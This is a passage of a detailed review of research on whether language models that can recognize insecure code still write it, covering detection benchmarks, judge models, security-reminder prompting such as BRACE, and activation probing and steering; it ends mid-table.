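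The same calculation for the other 19 models gives sums between 99% and 114%. Mistral-7B has the highest sum but the lowest F1 in the study. It flagged only 40% of the vulnerable programs, but it wrongly flagged only 14 of the 54 secure ones. I would give its lead little weight, because with so few secure programs each one moves the sum by almost two points, and the best of 20 models will look good partly by luck.

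The mix is lopsided because detection uses the same programs as classification, where "non-vulnerable" is one of 19 categories, and the researchers drew only 54 secure programs to keep the categories balanced. That works for classification, but it means that 90% of the programs in the yes-or-no detection test are vulnerable. Mou and colleagues call their score a weighted F1, which would average over both classes and give a detector that flags every program about 85%, but the published figures for all 20 models fit the ordinary F1. The researchers list a high rate of false positives among the main problems of current models, but leave it out of their headline claim about detection.

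### The same models on their own programs

Mou and colleagues also had each model review its own 324 completions. In the published table, the column headed "Recall" gives 63.14% for GPT-4o, 4.98% for ChatGLM3-6B and 87.98% for Mistral-7B, compared with 99.58%, 100% and 39.62% on the Codex programs. Taken at face value, these figures would mean that ChatGLM3-6B spots every flaw in another model's code and almost none in its own.

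The recall column is almost certainly mislabeled. Of GPT-4o's 324 completions, the oracle judged 236 secure and 88 vulnerable. GPT-4o's listed recall of 63.14% equals 149 out of 236, and no whole number out of 88 produces it. In all 20 rows, the "recall" is a whole-number share of the programs judged *secure*, which makes it specificity. The real recall can be calculated from the accuracy column. GPT-4o gave 217 correct answers, 149 of them on secure programs, so it flagged 68 of the 88 vulnerable programs.

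| Model | Flags among Codex's 477 vulnerable | Flags among Codex's 54 secure | Recall + specificity | Flags among own vulnerable | Flags among own secure | Recall + specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 469 | 48 | 109% | 66 of 81 | 65 of 243 | 155% |
| GPT-4o | 475 | 52 | 103% | 68 of 88 | 87 of 236 | 140% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 451 | 48 | 106% | 51 of 84 | 55 of 240 | 138% |
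| Qwen1.5-14B | 477 | 54 | 100% | 57 of 100 | 76 of 224 | 123% |
| Mistral-7B | 189 | 14 | 114% | 27 of 91 | 28 of 233 | 118% |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 477 | 54 | 100% | 78 of 83 | 229 of 241 | 99% |

ChatGLM3-6B is perfectly consistent because it flags nearly all code as vulnerable, whoever wrote it. The correction also reverses a conclusion in the paper. Mou and colleagues praise InternLM2-7B and Llama 3 8B for an excellent recall of 92% on code the models wrote, but the models left 92% of their secure programs unflagged and flagged only 28% and 21% of their vulnerable ones, respectively.

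For the commercial models, the corrected numbers are better evidence of a gap than the headline result. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 81 vulnerable programs and flagged 66 of them on review, but it also flagged about a quarter of its secure programs. The experiment by Blain and Noiseux did not include secure programs. Individual flags were still unreliable. Only 68 of GPT-4o's 155 flags on its own code were correct (44%), compared with 90% on the Codex programs, where almost any flag is correct.

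These models may have done so much better on their own code because Codex, an older model, wrote sloppier programs, and GPT-4o reported problems in nearly all of them, including the 54 that lacked the expected weakness. The two sets also got their labels from different sources, as the Codex labels came with the Copilot study, while a language model labeled the new completions.

Repair went the other way, with GPT-4o fixing 64% of the Codex programs but only 43 of its own 88 vulnerable ones (49%), and 17 of the 20 models did worse on their own flaws. This is probably a selection effect, because a model's own vulnerable programs are cases it has already got wrong once, whereas many of Codex's mistakes are ones a better model would never make. GPT-4o, for example, avoided SQL injection in all 18 completions where it was a risk, but avoided integer overflow in only 5 of 18 and command injection,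 in which user input reaches the operating system as a command, in only 6 of 18. A high score for spotting SQL injection in someone else's code is therefore no evidence of which flaws GPT-4o writes.

### A judge that agrees with people three times in four

The oracle for completion, repair and own-code review is VC-Judge, a version of Llama 3 8B that Mou and colleagues fine-tuned on about 15,000 examples. The prompt for each program named the weakness to look for and warned against assuming that the code was vulnerable. VC-Judge agreed with human annotators on 78% of completions of the original scenarios, 74% of completions of the harder variants and 78% of repaired programs. Agreement with the annotators was 70–75% for GPT-4o and 56–71% for the static analyzer CodeQL.

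VC-Judge is accurate enough to rank models. On the original scenarios, the published figures imply that it passed 25 insecure programs and flagged 22 secure ones, out of 216 in total. These errors nearly cancel, so its estimate of the share of secure programs was 1.4 percentage points too high.

The judge's mistakes don't cancel out when the question is whether a reviewer was right about a particular program. If they are unrelated to the reviewer's mistakes, they push recall plus specificity toward 100% and make the reviewer look worse than it is. But the judge and the reviewer are both language models and may well make the same mistakes, which would make the reviewer look better. GPT-4-Turbo's total of 155% could therefore be too high or too low.

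There are other reasons for caution. The first comparison used 216 programs, which is also the number of human-labeled completions in the judge's training data. If they are the same programs, the 78% was measured on training data. On the harder variants, an analyzer called ICD, which matches code against known insecure patterns, agreed with the humans on 73% of programs, almost as often as VC-Judge. Yet ICD missed so many flaws that it overestimated the share of secure programs by 26 points. When most programs are secure, a tool that rarely flags anything will agree with people fairly often.

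VC-Judge also checks for only one weakness per program. In a sample that the researchers examined by hand, about 8.3% of the programs contained a type of flaw that the scenario was not designed to elicit. Correctly pointing out such a flaw would have counted as a false alarm.

### Whether the two skills rise together

CoV-Eval also produced some evidence against a gap. Mou and colleagues ranked the 20 models on completion, repair and classification, and the order was roughly the same each time. Models that were worse at naming weaknesses also wrote more of them, which should not happen if recognizing and avoiding flaws are unrelated skills.

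Classification F1 and secure completion scores are loosely related. Their rank correlation, calculated from the published scores, is about 0.43, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relation. With 20 models, that falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. ChatGLM3-6B ranks last in classification but ties for fifth in secure completion. GPT-3.5-Turbo ranks fifth in classification and eighteenth in secure completion.

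A correlation across models also doesn't show that one skill improves the other, since larger and better-trained models tend to be better at everything. It is compatible with a gap between the two skills within each model. GPT-4-Turbo ranks near the top on both measures, but it still wrote 81 vulnerable programs and later flagged most of them.

Mou and colleagues tested more directly whether learning to recognize flaws helps a model avoid them. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 2,400 examples of secure code, then tried adding 400 examples of vulnerability detection. On the original scenarios, the share of secure programs rose from 63.0% to 64.8%, a difference of one program out of 54. On CyberSecEval, another benchmark, it rose from 26.3% to 35.4%. However, when they repeated the comparison on a model first trained on 20,000 general coding examples, the CyberSecEval score was 29.7% with or without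 the detection data. Repair improved in both comparisons, from 24.5% to 32.9% in the first and from 11.7% to 31.5% in the second.

A little training in detection reliably helped with fixing known flaws but not with writing secure code. This result comes from only one small, old model. The secure examples produced a much larger gain, raising the score on the original scenarios from 42.6% to 63.0%, but that gain is also hard to interpret because VC-Judge both selected the examples and graded the results.

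### Frontier models on 800 paired programs

Newer models still flag secure code as vulnerable. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests several candidate oracles for its prompting method, BRACE, on 400 vulnerable and 400 secure programs from CyberNative, a public dataset that pairs each coding task with a secure and an insecure solution.

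| Candidate | Flags among 400 vulnerable | Flags among 400 secure | Recall + specificity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 365 | 305 | 115% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet | 359 | 268 | 123% | 70% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 352 | 247 | 126% | 70% |
| ICD | 278 | 191 | 122% | 64% |
| CodeQL | 150 | 148 | 100.5% | 43% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, fine-tuned as a judge | 388 | 24 | 191% | 96% |
| Always answers "vulnerable" | 400 | 400 | 100% | 67% |

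GPT-5.5 caught 91% of the vulnerable programs, but it also flagged 76% of the secure ones. If the 800 programs are 400 complete pairs, it flagged both versions in at least about 270 pairs.

F1 depends heavily on the share of vulnerable programs in the test set. On this balanced set, GPT-5.5 scores 68%, barely above the 67% that a detector would get by flagging everything. With the same recall and specificity on CoV-Eval's mix of programs, GPT-5.5 would score about 91%, still below a detector that flags everything.

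DeepSeek V4 Pro also wrote code for CyberNative tasks, so the same dataset tests both skills. It flagged 88% of the vulnerable programs, but when it received only the task, the judge rated just 8% of its C++ programs, 34% of its Java programs and 11% of its Python programs safe. Summarizing the gap as "88% recognized, 83% written insecurely" would be misleading, because the model also flagged 62% of the secure programs and some CyberNative tasks call for something unsafe. One is to copy a 21-character string into a 10-character buffer with `strcpy`, a C function that does not check sizes. A model that complies has followed its instructions, and failing to object to them is a different problem from failing to notice the vulnerability.

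### Whether the "secure" programs are secure

Some of GPT-5.5's 305 flags counted as false alarms may be correct, because the programs labeled secure may not be. CodeQL flagged 148 of the secure programs and 150 of the vulnerable ones, which gives some reason to doubt the labels. A program labeled secure may also contain a different weakness, as the parameterized login function does.

The labels probably do carry some information, however. The fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B judge separated the two groups with 95.5% accuracy, so they differ in some regular way. The difference could be one of style, for instance if the secure solutions were longer, and a judge trained on similar data would learn it. But Xu and colleagues also labeled 142 generated Python programs by hand, and the judge matched 84% of those labels, while CodeQL matched 43%, fewer than random guessing would. The judge therefore learned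 something related to security, and CodeQL's failure to distinguish the two groups reflects its own limitations more than a problem with the labels.

Hidden flaws would also have to be extremely common to explain GPT-5.5's false alarms. In the CoV-Eval sample, which comes from a different dataset, 8.3% of programs had an unexpected flaw, far below 76%. GPT-5.5 also flagged at least 58 programs labeled secure that DeepSeek V4 Pro passed, and the two models can't both be right about those. Some of the false alarms are probably real flaws in mislabeled programs, but most probably are not. Someone would have to read a sample of the flagged programs to know the proportions.

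Xu and colleagues turned off the commercial models' optional reasoning, so the results reflect judgments made without it. The same models might do better with reasoning on.

### Different languages and different hints

Even a sound detection score would be hard to compare with a generation score, because the tests rarely match. Firouzi and Ghafari (2026), in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, reviewed the literature and found that detection studies rely mostly on collections of C and C++ code, while generation studies mostly use Python. CoV-Eval's scores are easier to compare because all its tasks are built from the same scenarios.

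The detection and generation prompts also differ. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) reports scores for both skills, and for most models its detection prompt names the category of weakness to look for. A developer who requests ordinary code gives no such hint, so any difference between the two scores would partly reflect the hint's effect.

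The choice of programming language changes what a model has to know to write secure code. Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, had 32 models write programs for 119 tasks in five languages, 100 times each, without mentioning security, and ran a functional test and an attack on every program. A program that checks the signed tokens websites use to recognize a logged-in user should accept only the signing algorithm it expects. Among working programs, 73% in Go and 71% in C got this wrong, but only 4% in Python did, because the Python library will not read a token unless the programmer names an algorithm. The models probably know no more about token security in Python than in Go, but the Python library leaves less room for the mistake, and no detection test would predict the difference.

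Newer models can also generate less secure code without any sign of lost security knowledge. In one group of tasks, older flagship models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek searched a text for a plain string. The newest ones treat the user's search term as a regular expression, a small pattern language, so an attacker can write a pattern that keeps the server busy for a very long time. This probably doesn't reflect lost knowledge of the attack. The newer models appear to introduce the risk by implementing a more capable search feature.

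Newer models write safer code overall. For OpenAI's flagship models, the share of programs that worked but did not withstand the attack fell from about 30% with GPT-4o to 13% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Among the newest flagship models, that was the lowest share, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest, at 28%. The 20 models in CoV-Eval are therefore a poor guide to how often current models write vulnerable code, though the comparison between their skills can still be useful.

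### Flaws that nobody had labeled

Some of the strongest evidence that models can recognize insecure code comes from outside benchmarks. In October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language that runs on nearly 70% of websites, released emergency patches for two critical flaws (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell*). The flaws had existed for decades and would let an attacker take over a server without a password, according to *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026). Researchers found them partly with an OpenAI model, which *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (Tom's Hardware) identifies as GPT-5.6 Sol.

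OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) describes critical flaws that the company's models found and patched in major browsers, the FreeBSD operating system and the Linux kernel. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports on a joint project in which the security firm's engineers used OpenAI's models on open-source software. In the first week, they found hundreds of bugs, proposed 64 code changes and filed 51 reports across 19 projects.

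Discoveries like these avoid two problems with the benchmarks. A model can't have memorized a flaw that nobody had found, and a working exploit shows that the flaw is real without a judge. For the kinds of flaw involved, these discoveries rule out the explanation that models have no usable grasp of security.

Publicized discoveries give neither recall nor specificity. Nobody knows how many flaws the models missed in the same code, and as Livshits argues, "not found" often means "not reached" in a large program. Most false alarms are removed before a discovery becomes public. Sabin notes that many earlier AI-generated reports turned out to be minor bugs or false alarms, and Trail of Bits describes maintainers having to separate real flaws from plausible-sounding false ones. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) explains that security engineers review the findings first, so the successes belong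 to both the model and its human reviewers.

A search for flaws can also involve far more effort than default generation. It can run for days and fail thousands of times, as long as it succeeds once and somebody can confirm the success. Santos de Moura and colleagues measured a modest version of this effect in code writing. When they gave models 50 attempts at each task instead of one and counted a task as solved if any attempt was both working and secure, the gap between working and secure code shrank in every family of models. A developer who accepts the first answer doesn't get this benefit.

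GPT-5.6 Sol's results vary widely across these measurements. It helped find flaws in PHP that people had overlooked for decades, and exploiting them took what security researchers called "an exceptionally complex chain of steps". But in the quick yes-or-no reviews by Rahman and colleagues, it flagged only 21% of insecure programs. It also shares a basic weakness with nearly every other model that Santos de Moura and colleagues tested. When a task involves writing a user's message to a log file, the models almost always copy the message unchanged, so an attacker can forge a log entry by including a line break. Adding one line of code would prevent this.

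## Experiments that mention security in the prompt

Suppose a user adds "make it secure" to the logging request, and the model then writes the missing line that removes line breaks. The added words explain neither what log forging is nor how to prevent it, so the model must already have had that knowledge. Comparing the two programs tests unused knowledge more directly than a detection score does, because the model writes code for the same task both times and the same oracle checks both programs.

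If the reminder changes nothing, that doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge, because it may have the knowledge and not recognize that the task calls for it. To write the login function safely, a model has to treat security as part of the job, recognize that a query containing user input is open to SQL injection, and know how to use placeholders. "Write secure code" covers only the first of these. "Avoid SQL injection" also names the risk, and an example of a parameterized query shows the fix. What a result shows about the model therefore depends heavily on how much the prompt says.

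### Insecure code by default

A security reminder can only help when a model would otherwise write insecure code, and how often that happens depends mostly on the tasks. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, built 450 tasks from 150 real vulnerabilities in seven programming languages. They cut out the flawed code, from a single function up to a large part of a project, and had a coding agent rewrite it from a description that doesn't mention security. They then ran hidden functional tests to check whether the new code worked, and an attack to check whether the vulnerability had returned. Claude Fable 5 did best, writing code that was both working and secure on 25.1% of the tasks. The other five models, all from 2026, did so on 16.4% to 24.7%.

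GPT-5.6 Sol's code worked and was secure on about 25% of these tasks, and worked but failed the security test on about 64%. The comparable figure for the same model in the experiments of Santos de Moura and colleagues was 13%. The difference comes largely from the choice of tasks. Wu and colleagues started from places where real developers had made a mistake, and they favored large projects and long fixes when choosing among public vulnerabilities.

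A third test gave a rate between these two. Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) found a known vulnerability in 44% of the programs that eleven models from summer 2026 wrote for 80 short tasks. The best model, GPT-5.5, had one in 32% of its programs. The tasks in all three tests invite a particular flaw, so these rates don't describe everyday programming. They are useful as baselines for the same models on the same tasks when the prompt changes.

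### BRACE, step by step

The largest effects come from BRACE, the prompting method for which Xu and colleagues needed an oracle. It splits the work between two models.

A selector model reads the task, without any code or answer key, and lists the weaknesses a programmer could plausibly introduce while carrying it out. For the login function, it might return CWE-89 for SQL injection and CWE-256 for storing passwords in plain text. In all the main experiments, the selector was Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google.

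A short program then checks each number against a local copy of the CWE catalog. It removes duplicates and numbers that don't exist, and replaces the selector's wording with the official name, description and recommended protections. If no valid numbers remain, it adds nothing to the task.

Finally, the target model receives the original task followed by these entries, with an instruction to keep the required functions, apply the protections and avoid the listed weaknesses. It writes the program once, and nobody reviews the result.

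Xu and colleagues tried this on six commercial models with reasoning turned off, using 142 tasks each in C++, Java and Python from the CyberNative dataset. They compared it with a prompt that gave only the task and one that added a general instruction to write secure code. The figures below are the shares of programs that their judge considered safe, averaged over the three languages. Refusals count as unsafe.

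| Model | Task alone | General security instruction | BRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.5% | 90.8% | 97.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.4% | 93.7% | 98.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 17.1% | 85.0% | 97.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.4% | 71.1% | 90.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 21.4% | 81.9% | 94.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 23.9% | 83.3% | 93.9% |
| Average | 21.8% | 84.3% | 95.4% |

The general instruction told the models that security matters but gave no information about any vulnerability, and it produced 62.5 of the 73.6 points of improvement. BRACE helped in all 18 combinations of model and language, but there was little left for it to fix.

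Four smaller open-weight models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, behaved differently. Xu and colleagues used them for control experiments that varied what the prompt said about the weaknesses.

| What the smaller models received with the task | Safe programs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.8% |
| A general security instruction | 33.9% |
| Randomly chosen CWEs, with descriptions and protections | 44.2% |
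| One CWE from the selector, number and name only | 83.0% |
| Three CWEs from the selector, numbers and names only | 88.0% |
| Full BRACE | 91.2% |

The random CWEs test whether any security text would work as well. The prompt had the same format and number of entries, but the entries were usually unrelated to the task, and the safe rate was 47 points lower than with the selector's choices. Relevance therefore accounts for most of the effect. Adding more entries doesn't make up for poor relevance. In C++ the safe rate peaked at around three to five CWEs and fell below 40% with 100, so including the whole catalog would be a bad idea.

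The runs with only numbers and names test whether BRACE teaches the models something. A line such as "CWE-89, SQL injection" doesn't mention placeholders, so a model that responds by using them already knew how. The official descriptions and protections added only about three points. This is good evidence that the models already knew most of the fixes, though some names nearly state the fix. CWE-120, for instance, is called "Buffer Copy without Checking Size of Input", which suggests adding a size check.

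### Was the knowledge dormant?

Xu and colleagues explain these results as "knowledge dormancy", meaning that a model already knows how to write the secure version but doesn't apply that knowledge unless the prompt mentions the relevant risk. Rahman and colleagues hold a similar view of capable models. This explanation has three weak points in the BRACE experiments: who names the risk, what the tasks ask for, and how the judge decides.

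The smaller models could often write the protection once someone named the danger, but they would rarely have named it themselves. Xu and colleagues asked several models to name the weakness that each of 119 coding tasks was designed to test. Gemma 4 31B had the exact CWE among its first three guesses for 58% of the tasks, compared with 9% to 33% for the four smaller models. The term "dormant knowledge" is therefore only partly accurate, because recognizing the danger is a large part of knowing how to write secure code.

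The objection is weaker for the commercial models, which improved by more than 60 points without a selector. *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (2025) is also relevant to the objection, because it had models write their own vulnerability hints before coding. The hints reduced insecure code, and their effect depended strongly on how relevant and precise they were.

The tasks are a bigger problem. In the `strcpy` task described earlier, the user explicitly asks for the unsafe copy. With BRACE, the model shortened the string and replaced `strcpy` with `strncpy`, setting its maximum copy length to fit the buffer. The resulting program is safe but prints only the first nine characters of the text.

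Xu and colleagues argue that a good assistant should correct such requests, and many users would agree. But part of the rise in safe C++ programs, from 8% to 90% with the general instruction, then reflects the model's willingness to depart from an explicit instruction. In these cases the security instruction permits the model to do something else, rather than reminding it of a danger. Nobody has counted how many CyberNative tasks are like this, so the size of the effect is unknown.

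The judge, the fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B model, was 83.8% accurate on the 142 Python programs labeled by hand. It passed 13 of the 60 vulnerable programs and flagged 10 of the 82 secure ones, or 12%. At that false-alarm rate, even flawless code would score only 88%, but the commercial models averaged almost 98% on Python with BRACE. The judge must therefore raise fewer false alarms on code written with BRACE than on the labeled sample.

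That could be because the BRACE programs are unusually clean. It could also be because the prompt tells the model to apply a list of protections, and the judge learned to associate their visible traces, such as length checks and extra validation, with the secure half of the dataset. Xu and colleagues don't report the judge's accuracy separately for each kind of prompt, so there's no way to tell from their numbers. The judge also doesn't check whether a program works.

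### Programs that have to run

Tests that run the code avoid most of these problems, and the gains measured this way are smaller. CWEval has 119 tasks in five languages, each with functional and security tests. Xu and colleagues had six open-weight models write ten programs per task and counted a task as solved if at least one of the ten both worked and was secure.

| Model | Task alone | General security instruction | BRACE |
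|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 30.3% | 30.3% | 42.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 39.5% | 48.7% | 59.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.7% | 57.1% | 65.5% |
| Qwen3 14B | 52.9% | 68.9% | 78.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 60.5% | 79.0% | 82.4% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 71.4% | 87.4% | 89.1% |
| Average | 49.7% | 61.9% | 69.6% |

The 20-point increase is smaller than the 74-point increase on CyberNative, but there was also less room for improvement. On 19% of the tasks, the models produced no working program in ten attempts, and a security prompt can't help with that. On another 31%, they produced working programs, but none that were also secure. The general instruction reduced this second share to 19%, and BRACE reduced it to 9%. So BRACE closed most of the security gap that the test could detect, at least for users willing to generate ten programs and pick the right one.

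The general instruction did not help Gemma 3 4B, the smallest model, but it helped the two largest a lot. For Qwen3.6 27B, naming the risks added less than two points to the gain from the general instruction. This result is the best support for dormancy in the study, because it rests on executed tests and shows that a larger model can identify the relevant risk itself once it is looking for one.

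Whole applications are harder. *BaxBench* (2025) combines 28 web applications, such as a login service or a file-sharing site, with 14 software frameworks to make 392 tasks. The test runs each application in an isolated container and attacks it. Xu and colleagues tested Gemma 4 31B on part of this benchmark, with one program per task. The share of applications that were both working and secure rose from 33.8% with the task alone to 37.3% with the general instruction and 42.2% with BRACE. Most of the gain was in Go, and JavaScript hardly changed. However, the share of applications that worked at all fell from 65.9% to 62.0%.

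Gemma 4 31B also selected the risks, so it had no help from a stronger model, only the catalog's text. The eight-point improvement is therefore a fair estimate of how much unused knowledge this procedure can bring out of one mid-sized model on realistic tasks, and it is much smaller than one would expect from the headline numbers.

Models still fail some tests even when told exactly what the tests check. BaxBench's developers publish results for a prompt that lists the tested weaknesses, which they regard as an unrealistic upper limit. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (Farinha, 2026) reports that this prompt raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 56.1% to 68.6%. When Farinha reran the 28 applications in one framework with the same model, the score rose from 17 to 23.

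He also tested his own tool, which uses only the task text to look up security requirements in a manual he wrote. With the tool, attacks succeeded against 3 of the 21 working applications, compared with 9 of 26 without it. But the number that were both working and secure rose only from 17 to 18, because five fewer applications worked. Two of the new failures came from security checks that a human reviewer would probably have approved. One application would not start because the benchmark's secret key is only 11 characters long, and another required passwords of at least eight characters, while the test logs in with "pass1".

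Farinha distinguishes a capability failure, where a model can't implement a protection, from a specification failure, where it doesn't guess that the protection is required. The distinction is useful because a model that omits a password rule under default generation may still know about password rules, and a model that adds one may be breaking a requirement that nobody told it about. His experiments are small, with one program per task, and he has an interest in the tool doing well.

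### Why some reminders barely help

Several studies found that a general reminder to write secure code had almost no effect. Blain and Noiseux, for example, measured a drop of only four percentage points in the share of vulnerable code. The reasons vary, but three recur: weak models, unsuitable oracles, and flaws too specific for a general reminder to address.

In *LLM-CSEC*, Shahid, Ahmed and Ranjan (2025) had ten models from 2023 and 2024 write C and C++ programs for 84 prompts, each based on a known weakness. In one condition, the system prompt was "You are a helpful assistant." In the other, it told the model that it was "really good at keeping things safe online" and at writing secure code. CodeQL flagged 22% of files in both conditions (187 of 836 without the security prompt and 181 of 810 with it). Another analyzer, Meta's CodeShield, flagged 36 files without the security prompt and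 43 with it.

Most of the ten models were small, and the results above show that small models respond little to general advice. The security prompt also described the assistant's talents instead of asking for anything, and it mentioned online safety, which has little to do with a C program that copies a string. Finally, by far the most common CodeQL warnings concerned ignored return values, as when a program reads a number without checking that the user typed one. Such carelessness is sometimes exploitable, but a model following the security prompt might reasonably have focused on other flaws.

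The security consultancy IOActive compared six levels of security prompting on nine models. *The Security Gap in AI-Generated Code* (Flood, 2026) reports an average security score for each level. The table separates the two Claude models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5, from the other seven, which are older OpenAI models and locally run open-weight models.

| What the prompt adds to the task | Two Claude models | Seven other models |
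|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55.6% | 57.4% |
| "Write secure code" | 60.4% | 53.7% |
| The type of threat | 59.1% | 55.1% |
| Detailed security principles | 60.6% | 55.7% |
| Examples of secure and insecure code | 60.8% | 57.9% |
| A request to review and fix the code | 61.7% | 55.7% |

The short suffix "write secure code" raised the scores of both Claude models and lowered the scores of the other seven. Flood concludes that the best level of prompting depends on the provider, and he recommends no security prompting for locally run models.

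That advice goes too far. If the scores are right, showing the seven models what secure code looks like improved their output by half a point. Some of these models are about the same size as those that Xu and colleagues raised from 34% to 88% just by naming the relevant weaknesses. Either the two sets of tasks have little in common or at least one of the oracles is very inaccurate. IOActive's oracle was its own collection of 72 automated detectors, which look for patterns in the code without running it. Like Blain and Noiseux's analyzer, they can miss a protection that doesn't take the expected form, and a security prompt makes elaborate protections more likely.

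The IOActive report also shows signs of carelessness. It gives the vulnerable share of Python programs as 60.5%, 43.4% and 33.7% in different places, and one table lists as GPT-4 a model that the next table lists as GPT-4o, with identical scores. The difference between the Claude models and the rest may be real, since stronger models tend to respond better. The differences of one or two points between levels aren't a sound basis for choosing prompts.

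*The Language of Security* (2026) reports that, when open-weight models wrote C, Java and Python, particular parts of a sentence and their position in the prompt significantly changed how likely the models were to write insecure code. If an experiment tests only one phrasing of a security reminder, a null result is therefore weak evidence about reminders in general.

Even with capable models and tests that run attacks against the code, many flaws remain after a security reminder. Wu and colleagues reran four of their agents with one added sentence asking for secure code free of plausible vulnerabilities. The share of solutions that both worked and were secure rose from 24.7% to 46.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and by about 16 points each for Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3. For DeepSeek V4 Pro it rose by one point, to 19.1%. On CyberNative, a general instruction had improved the same DeepSeek model by 54 points,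 so the model alone doesn't determine how much a reminder helps.

Wu and colleagues take the remaining failures as a sign that current models still lack secure-coding knowledge. That may be true for memory errors, unsafe file paths and unsafe loading of data, which are textbook material. Even with the reminder, the three more responsive agents solved only about half of those tasks. But they made almost no progress on information exposure, where a program reveals data it should withhold, or on server-side request forgery, where an attacker makes a server contact an address the attacker chooses. Avoiding these flaws depends on knowing which data is confidential and which addresses are off limits, and the task descriptions don't include this information. General knowledge can't supply rules that only the software's owner knows, although a cautious programmer would at least block the obvious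 cases or ask.

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) gives coding agents a general reminder to follow best security practices and avoid common vulnerabilities. This reminder has the same limitation, because it doesn't tell the agents where vulnerabilities are likely.

### Reasoning without a reminder

Letting a model reason before it answers might work as well as a security reminder if the model only needs time to consider security. The vendor Veracode compared reasoning and non-reasoning models on its 80 tasks, without mentioning security in the prompt. Reasoning models passed 56% on average and non-reasoning models 51%. Veracode suggests that the reasoning steps work like an internal code review.

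A difference of less than six points amounts to four or five tasks out of 80, and it may not be due to reasoning. The comparison covers over 100 models since 2023, and the reasoning models are mostly the newer ones, which might do slightly better anyway. Running the same model with reasoning on and off would isolate the effect of reasoning much better. Veracode also used its own scanner to judge security and checked only that the programs compiled, though it reports that a manual check of a small subset found very few programs that were secure just because they did nothing.

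The result fits other evidence that these models don't lack thinking time. All six models in the *Last Secure Code Benchmark* ran at their highest reasoning setting and still left the code insecure in most tasks. The models that Han and colleagues tested seldom used their reasoning to repair a vulnerable draft. By contrast, the commercial models in the BRACE experiments ran with reasoning turned off and improved greatly after a single instruction.

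Longer reasoning is especially unlikely to help when the prompt leaves out the relevant facts. Models passed only 12% of Veracode's log-injection tasks. According to Veracode, when a model completes a single function, the prompt doesn't show whether a variable holds text from a user, so the model either relies on the variable's name or adds no protection. Even without that information, the model could remove line breaks from everything it writes to the log, which would be harmless in nearly every program.

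## Measurements inside the model

In the experiments with reminders, researchers infer what a model knows from what it writes. With an open-weight model, they can also examine the numbers it computes as it writes. If those numbers differ between flawed and sound code while the model's answers do not, the model holds information about security that never reaches its output. Several studies report this pattern, but they disagree about how much information there is and whether it influences the code the model writes.

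### Activations, probes and steering

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for the token, called an activation, which the next layer uses as its input. Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta used in much of this research, has 32 layers, and each activation has 4,096 numbers. The layers also mix in information from earlier tokens, so the activation at the last token of the login function can reflect how the function builds its query.

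A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations. To build one for SQL injection, they might run 100 functions that join strings and 100 that use placeholders through the model, record the activation *a* at the last token of each, and fit weights *w* and a constant *b* so that

score = w · a + b

comes out positive for the flawed functions and negative for the sound ones. The model itself doesn't change.

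Steering changes a model's activations while it writes code. Researchers compute a direction *v* by subtracting the average activation for insecure code from the average for secure code. They then replace the activation *a* at a chosen layer with *a* + α*v*, where α sets the strength. In *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B complete a function that records a stock purchase in a database. The model built the SQL command by joining strings when they subtracted the direction, and used placeholders when they added it.

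A probe can succeed by using information that the model itself does not use. In the login example, a probe could classify every function correctly by detecting question marks, because only the parameterized queries contain them. Because researchers label the probe's training examples, it can also learn to detect vulnerabilities from a difference in how the model represents the two kinds of query, even if the model does not represent either kind as dangerous.

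Researchers can rule out some of these shortcuts. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) used a probe to predict whether Qwen3-4B would solve a programming task from the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model wrote anything. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.881. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Prompt length alone gave 0.657. After Di Cicco removed the linear effect of length from the activations, the probe still reached 0.842, so it was mostly detecting something other than length.

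Even a probe that passes such checks shows only that the information is present. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

### Probing compared with asking

Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code*, used both prompts and probes to test three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight coding model. Their data came from SVEN, a dataset of functions before and after a security fix, which covers nine types of flaw. Each prompt contained a description of one type, two flawed and two sound examples, and a function for the model to judge with yes or no. They also trained a separate probe for each type on the model's activation at the last token of the same kind of input.

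The table shows each method's accuracy and the results when Yu and colleagues steered along the probe's own direction, *w*. "Secure" is the share of generated programs in which CodeQL found none of the main weaknesses. "Working" is the share of tasks solved on HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises with tests.

| Model | Asked | Probe | Secure, unsteered | Secure, steered | Working, unsteered | Working, steered |
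|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
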